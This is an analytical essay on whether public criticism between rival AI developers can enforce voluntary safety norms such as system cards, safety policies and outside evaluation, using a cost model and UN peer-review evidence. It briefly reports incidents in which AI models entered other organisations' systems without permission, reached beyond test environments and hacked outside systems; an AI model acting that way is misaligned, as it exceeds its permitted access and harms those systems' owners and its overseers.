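# Can public criticism among competing AI developers enforce safety norms?

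## AI safety promises that carry no penalty

Developers of the most advanced AI models have promised governments and the public that they will test those models for dangerous abilities, report what they find and let outsiders check. Most of these promises carry no legal penalty. The people best placed to notice a broken promise often work for a competitor, and they sometimes speak up. In July 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised their rival xAI for releasing its model Grok 4 without the customary safety report. A fine gives a company an obvious reason to keep its word, but a complaint from a rival's employee does it no harm unless someone else, perhaps a customer or a regulator, reacts.

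### The main safety norms

A safety norm is a practice that people in and around the industry widely expect developers to follow, whether or not the law requires it. Four such norms matter most here.

Developers are supposed to publish a system card, which some companies call a model card, when they release a model. The card reports the developer's safety tests and their results, such as how much the model could help someone make a biological weapon or how well it can break into computer systems. If the developer publishes the card two months late, the public uses the model for those two months while only the developer can judge its risks.

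Developers are also supposed to keep a frontier safety policy, which is a published set of rules for the safeguards they will apply as their models reach dangerous capabilities. These policies mostly take an if-then form. For example, if tests show that a model could give a novice real help in building a weapon, the developer must tighten the model's security and add stronger safeguards against misuse before releasing it. An outsider can compare the policy with the system card and ask whether the developer followed its own rules.

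The third norm is testing before deployment, which includes "red-teaming", or deliberate attempts to make a model do harm. President Biden's executive order on AI required developers to report safety test results to the US government, but President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 setting up a pre-release review of the most capable models, but the review is voluntary.

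Finally, developers are expected to allow outside evaluation: someone other than the developer tests the model, or checks that the developer's controls work.

Breaches of some of these norms are much easier to spot than breaches of others. Anyone can see on release day that a system card is missing, but few people beyond the developer and the outside evaluator will know whether the evaluator had enough time and access to do a proper job. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that make parts of these norms compulsory, but all four norms started as expectations, and much of their content still comes from pledges.

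### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

The Biden White House secured the first big set of pledges from sixteen companies in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Eight more, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

The signatories accepted eight commitments, which Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, group under three duties:

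- **Safe products.** Companies would red-team their models, using both their own staff and outsiders, and share information about risks with governments and each other.
- **Secure systems.** They would protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and reward outsiders who report flaws.
- **Public trust.** They would develop ways to mark AI-generated content, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and put AI to work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

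Public reporting is the closest of the eight to a promise to publish a system card.

The July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so a company whose new model only matched its best competitor's could argue that they didn't apply. In September the White House changed this to cover models more powerful than the company's own most advanced one. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered the same issues, and the commitments outlasted Biden's executive order.

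xAI never signed the 2023 commitments. It did sign the next set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework, the document that now usually goes by the name of frontier safety policy, before the following summit in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below them, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. That is arguably the most demanding promise that developers have made as a group, although each company chooses its own thresholds.

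### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump and six executives signed the newest pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI.) The executives were Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. In the few months before the signing, Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

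The Accord asks each company for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they should keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
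3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that problems get fixed.

Trump told reporters that the Accord was "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). According to the Accord's text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Accord contains no penalties and had no timeline when it was signed. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed in 2023, attended the meeting but declined to sign. Zuckerberg, one of the signatories, helped to shape the pledge, according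 to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026).

The Accord's wording gives little reason to expect that rivals will police it. It holds every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely" (quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026), and none of its four layers includes a duty to watch the other companies. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and the four layers include no duty to publish the findings, so a competitor may well never learn that an audit had gone badly. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set standards, and they could use those meetings to complain to each other privately.

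In October Trump named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force, which is in charge of following up on the Accord. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it. The force has no statutory authority and no budget. Its leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but its first official meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

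Deadlines for the pledges were announced on 3 December 2026. By the end of that month, each signatory is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet its deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December and still have no completed audit a year later.

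On the day the new dates came out, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance that prosecutors will use to judge compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. The guidance can put legal pressure on companies, but it is not part of the Accord. Prosecutors weigh a compliance programme when they are investigating a company for a suspected offence, and the guidance does not make missing an Accord deadline an offence.

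Opinions of the Accord divided quickly. Amodei called it only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the companies with "accepting responsibility". Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Rugaber and colleagues observed that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps in some form, or had committed to them before, which makes the Accord easier to keep but makes it harder to tell whether it changed anything.

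### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

In 2025, Wang and colleagues checked whether the sixteen companies that signed the 2023 pledges had kept them, using evidence up to 31 December 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and scored each company on every indicator, making 480 judgements in all. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count.

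The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. All six scored at least 60% and belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. The scores don't show whether membership helped, because big companies with large safety teams are the most likely to join such a body and might have scored well anyway.

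Companies scored lowest by far on the security of model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, which later signed the Accord. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored above zero.

I think these scores, especially the security figure, are weaker proof of broken promises than they look. Wang and colleagues scored silence as failure, but a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about how it guards its weights. Some of the sixteen companies barely develop models of their own, so a promise to protect weights fits them poorly. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence of what they did. The scores measure publicly visible compliance, and true compliance may have been higher.

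Peer criticism, though, depends on visible compliance, since a rival's researcher usually has to rely on the same public documents. Wang and colleagues put much of the blame on the pledges' vague wording and the lack of any system for monitoring them. They recommended that future commitments state what evidence would show completion, and suggested that companies report on their progress six months after signing. They argued that such a report should help show whether a company had changed its behaviour or had simply promised what it would have done anyway.

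### What counts as enforcement, and whose criticism

Enforcement here means a change in conduct caused by an expected penalty, which could be a fine, a lost contract, a recruit who goes elsewhere or a tougher law. The penalty need not be imposed. A developer that publishes a system card on time because it fears the reaction to a late one has responded to enforcement, even if no one ever criticizes it. If it publishes on time because its staff think that is right, enforcement played no part, but the two cases look identical from outside.

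On 28 September 2026, in the week of the Accord, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. It may have feared the consequences of a bad release, or it may simply have judged the model unsafe. Only fear of the consequences would count as enforcement, and the halt alone does not show which reason OpenAI had.

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) uses an account of accountability from political theory that has three conditions: others can observe the conduct, a competent body can demand that the actor justify it, and that body can impose consequences. Rost considers voluntary commitments by developers the weakest of the six institutional designs in the study, and includes them because they are the mechanism actually operating for the most capable systems. A rival's criticism can help with the first condition by pointing out a breach, and it can put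 pressure on a company to explain itself, but somebody else has to impose the consequences.

Peer criticism means public criticism of one developer's safety conduct by another developer, its leaders or its staff. A general warning that the industry is moving too fast does not count, because it is not about a particular developer. Private complaints do not count either.

Professional campaigners, journalists and governments also criticise AI developers. When the White House was considering a working group on AI in May 2026, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said that the move recognised that Big Tech "cannot self-regulate" (Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*). Journalists can reveal what a company would rather keep private. On the day of the Accord, as Basu noted, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before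 the company's models began hacking outside systems. A warning from the Super Intelligence Force is implicitly backed by state power, which no competitor has.

We need to separate the influence of each of these critics because a developer may respond to several at once. If it publishes a missing report after a rival's complaint, a newspaper investigation and a letter from a regulator, we cannot assume that the rival's complaint was the only cause, and it may have had no effect.

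Criticism from former staff is hard to classify because they may soon work for a competitor. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team at OpenAI working on the control of future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products. Leike joined Anthropic later that month. When he made the criticism, he was a departing employee with inside knowledge. If he had made it two weeks later, OpenAI could easily have dismissed it as coming from a competitor.

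## How public criticism can make a company comply

A complaint like Leike's can change a company's conduct only if six conditions are met in order: there is a clear norm, a developer visibly breaks it, someone makes an accusation, an audience believes it, the audience's reaction hurts the developer, and the developer decides it would be better off complying.

### Where the chain can break

The norm that developers publish a system card with each model release is about as clear as safety norms get, because anyone can check whether the card exists on release day. A norm that asks for "adequate" testing is much easier to dispute. Frontier safety policies have a different weakness, because each developer writes its own and can rewrite it. Anthropic downgraded its policy in February 2026 under competitive pressure, according to *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026).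 Rivals can criticise such a change, but they can't accuse a company of breaking a rule it has already dropped.

Someone outside the company also has to be able to see the breach. Poor security around model weights, for example, may stay hidden until someone steals them. Somebody then has to criticize the company publicly. A competitor that notices the breach may keep quiet because its own record is no better, and if it does speak, listeners will wonder about its commercial motives.

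The audience may not be able to judge the accusation, or even tell the accused company from its competitors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of how insurers might make AI companies more careful, points out that customers can see the reputation of a company or a whole industry more readily than the quality of one product. If the public thinks of "AI companies" as one group, a careless developer benefits from the precautions its competitors take. The study found the everyday reliability of AI products fairly easy to check, because reviewers and benchmarks cover it. It found no evidence on rare, severe accidents, because none had happened yet, and most safety norms are about that kind of accident. A customer can tell within an hour that a model writes bad code, but has no similar way to check whether it would help someone make a biological weapon.

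People who believe the accusation may still do nothing. For example, a customer may disapprove of a missing safety report but renew the contract anyway. If people do act, the loss still has to affect whoever makes the decision. A research team that loses two good recruits over the missing report may have no say over release dates.

Finally, the developer weighs the loss from the criticism against the burden of complying. It may also find an easier option in cosmetic compliance, which meets the visible form of the norm without serving its purpose. For example, it could publish a three-page card with no useful results.

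### A simple model of the decision

A short inequality captures most of this. A developer complies when

p × (s × H − b) > c

- **p** is the chance that someone notices a breach and criticises it.
- **s** is the share of the audience that believes the criticism and acts on it.
- **H** is what the developer would lose if the whole audience acted.
- **b** is what the developer gains from defiance, such as the goodwill of customers or politicians who dislike safety rules.
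- **c** is the cost of compliance.

A developer that complies always loses c, while one that breaks the norm loses nothing unless someone criticises it, in which case it loses s × H and gains b. The left side is therefore the expected loss from a breach.

In a made-up example, p = 0.8 and, in millions of dollars, c = 20, H = 500 and b = 10. If a tenth of the audience acts (s = 0.10), the developer loses 50 and gains 10, for a net loss of 40. The expected loss is 0.8 × 40 = 32, which is more than c, so the developer complies. If only a twentieth acts (s = 0.05), the expected loss is 0.8 × (25 − 10) = 12, which is less than c, so the developer breaks the norm. It complies when more than 7% of the audience acts.

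The other quantities can tip the decision too. H is 500 in every row here:

| Case | p | s | b | c | Expected loss from a breach | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.8 | 0.10 | 10 | 20 | 32 | Yes |
| Half as many people act | 0.8 | 0.05 | 10 | 20 | 12 | No |
| Criticism is half as likely | 0.4 | 0.10 | 10 | 20 | 16 | No |
| The norm costs ten times as much | 0.8 | 0.10 | 10 | 200 | 32 | No |
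| Defiance pays six times as well | 0.8 | 0.10 | 60 | 20 | −8 | No |

If a developer gains more from defying public criticism than it loses from being criticised, more publicity would make breaking the norm more attractive.

The inequality leaves out the option of breaking the norm and putting things right only after a complaint. Suppose the audience completely forgives a late system card. A developer that waits has a 0.8 chance of having to pay 20, so it will wait, because waiting costs 16 on average and publishing on time costs 20. The threat of criticism gets cards published on time only if the audience holds the lateness itself against the developer.

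Developers also have to guess p and s, so a critic who makes a developer overestimate s has as much effect as one who actually persuades people.

### Recruits and staff

Developers face several audiences, each with its own s and H. A single person's choice probably matters most among skilled researchers. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta was offering some of them pay packages of $100 million. If one researcher is worth anywhere near that much to a company, losing one over a missing system card could cost more than publishing the card.

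Amodei says he has used this scarcity to spread safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay on slowing AI development, he writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because it was known for "some responsible or positive practice X". He asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned* (Fore, 2026) quotes a similar account he gave at a conference in 2024. In that version, the candidate should write up a list of reasons for the rejected company. After five such lists, Amodei said, the company "gets really sick of it" and soon has a team doing the same thing.

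These messages are private, so they aren't peer criticism. But they show how a developer could be hurt without much of the chain, since nobody has to prove a breach or interest a journalist. A person the company wanted to hire tells it directly that they turned it down and why. Amodei thinks that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and that all of this works better when the company setting the example also leads the industry.

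The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this "a cool dynamic" and thinks its effects are usually good. But *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) warns that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have to show that they fit its culture, so they may cite X because Anthropic wants to hear it. The rejected company then gets a false impression of how much X matters to recruits.

In the model, his objection is that rivals may be overestimating s. The method would still work, at least for a while, because a company that wrongly believes it is losing recruits over X still has a reason to adopt X. But it would be fragile, because a rival that began to suspect flattery could ignore later lists. The objection also means that a rival's adoption of X is poor evidence that researchers care about X. Amodei has an obvious interest in the story, and he doesn't name the practice or the companies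 that copied it.

The independent evidence on what researchers want is suggestive at best. In 2025, Anthropic retained 80% of its staff, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta, according to the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025). Reporting on these figures, Fortune (2025) said that Anthropic's commitment to safety appeared to have attracted some top engineers, but also that its new models were beating OpenAI's and Google's at software engineering. Researchers might well have come for the models. DeepMind's figure is almost as high as Anthropic's, so a reputation for safety can't explain much of the gap between the two companies. By August 2026, a quarter of the researchers leaving DeepMind were going to Anthropic, according to The Business Index's *Anthropic Is Now DeepMind’s Top Talent Drain, Data Shows* (2026), but we can't infer their reasons from that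 count.

Money makes the reasons even harder to separate. When Anthropic employees turned down Meta's offers in 2025, Amodei credited their belief in the mission. Fore reports that the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so those who stayed also did very well financially.

There are clearer signs that some staff care a great deal. According to The State of AI, a researcher named Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 for its safety reputation and then resigned, warning that leading developers were "gambling with our lives" (quoted in Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*). So a reputation for safety can also lead a company's own staff to hold it to a higher standard. WrittenlyHub's *1.5 Million Users Are Quitting ChatGPT* reports that more than 600 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter backing Anthropic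 in its early 2026 dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use. But employees give up much less by signing a letter than by resigning, and the model includes only people whose actions hurt the company.

### Business customers

Large companies seem to choose AI models mainly for what the models can do. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed executives at 100 big firms for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in OpenAI. They found that 78% of the firms used OpenAI's models in their operations and 44% used Anthropic's. Anthropic had gained more ground than any other leading developer since May 2025, which Wang, Kahl and Xu attribute to its most advanced models, especially for software development and data analysis. They don't list safety reputation as a reason for the shift, though it may have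 played a part.

The same survey found that 81% of the firms were using or testing three or more families of models. Such a customer could punish a developer fairly easily by sending more of its work to another supplier it already has. But the survey also found that switching costs were rising.

Business customers care about some kinds of safety. In a survey by the analyst firm Futurum, 51% of organisations named data handling and privacy controls among their top criteria for choosing an AI supplier, ahead of price at 45%. But these controls protect the customer's own data. If a developer doesn't test whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon, the risk falls mostly on other people, so customers have less reason to pay for that testing.

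Some customers may even penalise a developer for being careful. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development worried some of their startup customers in September 2026. These customers had some reason to worry, because OpenAI had paused its largest reinforcement learning run, training in which a model learns from rewards, in August. It did so after researchers rated its model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity risk under the company's safety policy. According to Voss, the pause cut off some business customers mid-task without warning.

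### Consumers

The best test of consumer pressure came at the end of February 2026. Anthropic had lost its Pentagon contract after refusing to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI promptly made its own deal with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*. A boycott campaign called QuitGPT followed and mobilised more than 1.5 million people, according to the OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026).

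Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, tracked the effects using data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. On Saturday 28 February, US uninstalls of ChatGPT's app rose 295% from the previous day, and one-star reviews rose 775%. Anthropic's assistant, Claude, reached the top of Apple's US App Store, and on 2 March its daily US downloads exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time.

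These are large changes in small daily flows. ChatGPT's daily users in the US were down only 2% from the week before, and its mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's. If s is roughly 2%, then with the made-up H of 500 the developer loses 10. This equals its gain from defiance, so criticism gives it no net reason to comply.

The 2% figure could be too high or too low as a measure of the effect. New users may have offset some of the departures, and losing a paying subscriber costs OpenAI more than losing a free user. Alberto's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* reported that ChatGPT was losing both subscribers and market share. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) called the long-term effect on Anthropic's business unclear.

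Still, consumers would probably never do much more than this. The dispute was about weapons and surveillance, involved the president, and gave people a well-known alternative to switch to. None of this is true of a late system card. ChatGPT users also seem to value convenience highly. In the survey behind *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), they rated the interface and the fit with their work as more important reasons for adopting ChatGPT than better output.

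The $200 million contract belongs in c, although it looks like a gain from defiance. A company that refuses such a contract on principle gives up the money whether or not anyone would have criticised it for accepting. Only money that a company earns by being seen to defy critics belongs in b.

### Investors

Companies tell investors that a bad reputation for AI safety could hurt them. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with corporate filings, quotes a January 2024 annual report warning that problems with AI "may result in reputational harm and increased liability exposure". Such warnings are weak evidence, because lawyers have good reason to list any risk that might later prompt a lawsuit. By including them, companies acknowledge that H is above zero, but the warnings don't show how many investors would act.

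Anthropic's flotation is better evidence of what investors will accept. In its prospectus, the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It also told investors that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*, 2026). Investors still put in $81 billion, and by 30 November the shares had risen 26% above their initial price. They were evidently willing to buy into a company that spends money on safety, though they may have wanted the growth and only tolerated the safety spending.

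Share prices have sometimes fallen when governments published data on companies' pollution, but an AI developer's investors may fear caution more than carelessness. Before Anthropic's IPO, SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicted that analysts could judge the company slow and too safe if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot first. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), industry insiders said that the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's founders hold a special class of shares that will largely let them run the company indefinitely. Unhappy shareholders would therefore struggle to make the company either more or less cautious.

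### Regulators

A regulator differs from the other audiences because it can affect a developer by acting alone. An agency with the right powers can fine the developer or keep its model off the market, whereas losing one customer in a million makes no difference to the developer. For a regulator, s is therefore best read as the chance that it acts. A rival's complaint could raise that chance by pointing the agency to a breach it had missed.

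Fear of regulators may also explain changes that seem to result from peer pressure. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* argues that similar safety frameworks at rival companies don't prove that Anthropic led the others to raise their standards, since all of them faced the same regulatory pressure. This is a fair challenge to Amodei's story about recruits. If a competitor adopts a safety practice after five recruits turn it down and a new bill appears in the state legislature, the bill may be the only cause.

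Governments don't always support the safety norm, however. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use, Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a national security risk. A district court ruled in August that the government was retaliating against Anthropic. In September, an appeals panel let the designation stand, and the company is now seeking a rehearing by the full appeals court. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases. The government here penalized the company with the stricter safeguards, and a competitor would have to weigh the risk of similar treatment.

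### Why some norms cost so much more than others

Publishing a system card usually takes little work. A developer that has already run the tests needs some staff time to write them up and decide which details would help attackers or competitors. Publishing is harder if the results are embarrassing, and much harder if the developer never ran the tests. Outsiders therefore have reason to be suspicious of a missing card, because the developers with the most to hide benefit most from not publishing.

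Delaying a model is far more expensive. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, or about $5.6 billion a month. Customers would keep paying for the older models during a delay, so Anthropic would lose only part of that. But if a month's delay cost it even a tenth of a month's revenue, c would be $560 million. With the other made-up numbers unchanged, the expected loss from a breach would be only $392 million, even if the entire audience acted. A company that size would also have a larger H, but it would be weighing a certain loss against a possible one.

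Developers sometimes accept expensive delays. Anthropic put off pre-training a new model (the first and longest stage of training) for more than a month to improve its defences against the theft of model weights, according to EconoTimes's report on the prospectus. Amodei has also said that Anthropic had an early version of Claude before ChatGPT came out in 2022 and held it back for fear of starting an arms race. He called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). Anthropic did not say that either delay was a response to public criticism. Companies may accept delays this expensive more readily out of conviction, or to protect their own property, than to satisfy a competitor.

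Outside evaluation falls in between, because the developer has to give up staff time and some secrecy but can keep training and selling models while the evaluators work. Anthropic has brought in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's, without waiting for its competitors to do the same. But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the company will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. Slowing down alone hurts a developer mostly because it falls behind competitors who carry on, so c would be much lower for each developer if they all slowed down together.

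## Why rivals criticise each other and when they are believed

Every developer benefits when its competitors follow a safety norm, because this probably reduces accidents and public anger at AI companies in general. A developer gets these benefits no matter who enforces the norm, but only the accuser risks retaliation. The target may search the accuser's record for lapses or stop cooperating with it on shared standards. Each developer would therefore prefer that someone else speak up, which economists call a free-rider problem.

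In a made-up example, a single accusation would make a developer publish its missing system card, and five other developers would each gain $4 million as a result. Whichever of the five makes the accusation can expect to lose $10 million through retaliation. Together they would gain $20 million, which is more than the accuser would lose, but none of them will make the accusation because its own gain would be only $4 million.

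Competition can solve this. If one of the five also expects to win customers worth 8 from the target, it gains 12 in all and speaks up. But the audience can see that gain too, and may suspect that the accuser would have criticised a trivial breach just as strongly.

In the model, a commercial motive raises the chance of criticism (p) but lowers the share of the audience that acts on it (s). With the earlier made-up numbers, doubling p from 0.4 to 0.8 while halving s from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the target's expected loss from 16 to 12. The loss falls because the target gains its reward for defiance every time someone criticises it, even if the critic persuades no one. More frequent criticism can therefore deter less if the audience trusts it less.

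### Why two offenders keep quiet

Suppose two developers have both released models without system cards. Either could win customers worth 8 by accusing the other, but the other would immediately point to the accuser's own missing card, costing the accuser 15. As long as each expects the other to retaliate, both stay silent without needing an agreement or even a conversation.

Either developer could end the standoff by publishing its card, because it could then criticise its rival without being accused of the same failure. But outsiders may hear least about the norms that every developer breaks, and they could easily mistake the lack of criticism for compliance.

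Anthropic and OpenAI were fairly quiet about each other for years. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash*, reports that OpenAI avoided naming Anthropic and that Anthropic mostly talked about its own principles instead of its rivals' failings. Mutual fear would explain this, but so would a lack of interest in a public quarrel.

### What happens when states review each other

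Governments provide much better data on criticism between rivals. The United Nations' Universal Periodic Review, which began in 2008, now examines every member state's human rights record about every four and a half years. Other states share 140 minutes to make recommendations, and the state under review must say publicly which ones it accepts. Like AI developers, the reviewing states have their own interests, and some break the norms they invoke.

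Terman and Voeten (2017), in *The relational politics of shame*, analysed 41,066 recommendations from the first 20 sessions. They scored each one from 1 (praise or a minor request) to 3 (a demand that the state change its behaviour). States accepted 96% of recommendations scored 1, 84% of those scored 2 and 56% of those scored 3. Terman and Voeten then tested four kinds of political tie between the critic and the target: similar voting in the UN General Assembly, a military alliance, arms sales and aid. They controlled for the topic and severity of each recommendation and for stable differences between countries, such as a habit of accepting almost everything.

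In general, friends criticised more gently, but targets were more likely to accept what they said:

| Tie between critic and target | How much softer the criticism was (3-point scale) | Change in acceptance, all recommendations | Change in acceptance, most demanding only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer UN voting (by one standard deviation) | 0.13 | +6 points | +8 points |
| Military alliance | 0.04 | +1 point (not significant) | +2 points (not significant) |
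| Critic sells arms to target | 0.03 (not significant) | +5 points | +6 points |
| Critic gives aid to target | 0.82 | +9 points | +5 points (not significant) |

The aid figures look large because they describe extreme cases, in which the critic gives all its aid to the target or the target gets all its aid from the critic. The effect of aid on acceptance also disappeared in some versions of the analysis. Alliances did raise acceptance by three points when Terman and Voeten left voting out of the analysis, perhaps because allies tend to vote alike.

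They give two reasons for this. A state has little to gain from attacking a friend, so when it does, the target can infer that it really cares about the issue. The target also wants to protect a useful relationship. An enemy's criticism is easy to dismiss as a smear, and accepting it can look like surrender. Criticism between friends wasn't especially rare, and military allies made 1,454 of the most demanding recommendations to each other.

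The first part of this explanation applies to AI better than the second. An audience can reason that a developer wouldn't attack a business partner without good cause, but most rivals don't supply anything the target is afraid to lose. The closest equivalents to an arms supplier would be a developer's cloud provider and its large investors, and both have strong reasons to keep their complaints private.

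These effects are also smaller than they look, because a state can accept a recommendation and then ignore it. According to a count by the non-profit UPR Info, cited by Terman and Voeten, by the middle of the cycle states had at least partly carried out 48% of the recommendations they accepted and 19% of the others. Even if acceptance caused that whole gap, a six-point rise in the acceptance rate would raise the share carried out by less than two points. Acceptance probably didn't cause all of it, since governments like to accept what they already plan to do. A state's friends may also know which requests it will welcome, and the controls for topic and severity would not fully capture this.

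The review also offers a partial test of whether states keep quiet about each other's failings. Diplomats have described states going easy on one another because they expect similar treatment. When Tunisia was reviewed in 2008, more than 50 of the 64 states that spoke used their time to congratulate it. But Terman and Voeten found no sign that states were gentler in years when they faced review themselves. This is some evidence against a simple fear of retaliation, but it is not very strong, because every state knows its turn will come within a few years.

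Adversaries differ from friends in what they criticise as well as how harshly. In *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime*, Terman and Byun found that in the same reviews, geopolitical adversaries were more likely to shame each other over sensitive issues that undermine a government's status and legitimacy, while friendly states tended to choose safer topics. They argue that the stronger a norm is, with more severe consequences for violators, the more incentive states have to use it politically.

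If AI developers behave similarly, they will choose the accusations that most damage a competitor, even if other breaches are more dangerous. A regulator that acted on rivals' complaints would make those complaints more powerful, but also give developers more reason to file opportunistic ones.

North Korea is an extreme case of an accuser that doesn't meet its own standard. It has made about 120 recommendations in these reviews, including one urging Australia to end "deep-rooted racism". *Who gets picked on and why?* (Jang and Woo, 2025) found that it directed more of its condemnation at states that vote differently from it at the UN or impose sanctions on it. Its accusations could still be true, but its choice of targets reflects its foreign policy more than the targets' human rights records. Terman and Voeten found that a critic's own record also matters to the target. States were about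 four percentage points more likely to accept a recommendation for each unit by which the critic outscored them on an index of rights protection.

### What the accuser gains at home

Accusers can benefit even when the target ignores them. *How Does Shaming Human Rights Violators Abroad Shape Attitudes at Home?* (Bassan-Nygate, 2025) reports two survey experiments in the United States. In the first, 1,200 people read about an imaginary foreign country that violated human rights. Some, chosen at random, were also told that the US government had condemned the country at the UN. The violations continued in both versions.

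The condemnation raised approval of the US government's handling of the situation from 3 to 5.3 on a 7-point scale. It also raised people's belief that their government respected human rights, from 3.7 to 5.4, although they had learned nothing about its conduct at home. In the second experiment, with 3,000 people, the gains were smaller but still large, at 1.4 points and 1 point. People rewarded their government for criticising an ally at least as much as for criticising a country that wasn't an ally.

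The first experiment also found a slight fall in opposition to torture in the US, from 5.8 to 5.6. Psychologists call this moral licensing, in which people who feel that they or their group have behaved well become more tolerant of bad behaviour. The evidence for it here is weak, since the second experiment found the effect only after adjusting for other factors. But a similar effect among a developer's supporters would be worrying, because criticism of a rival's safety record could make them less demanding about the developer's own.

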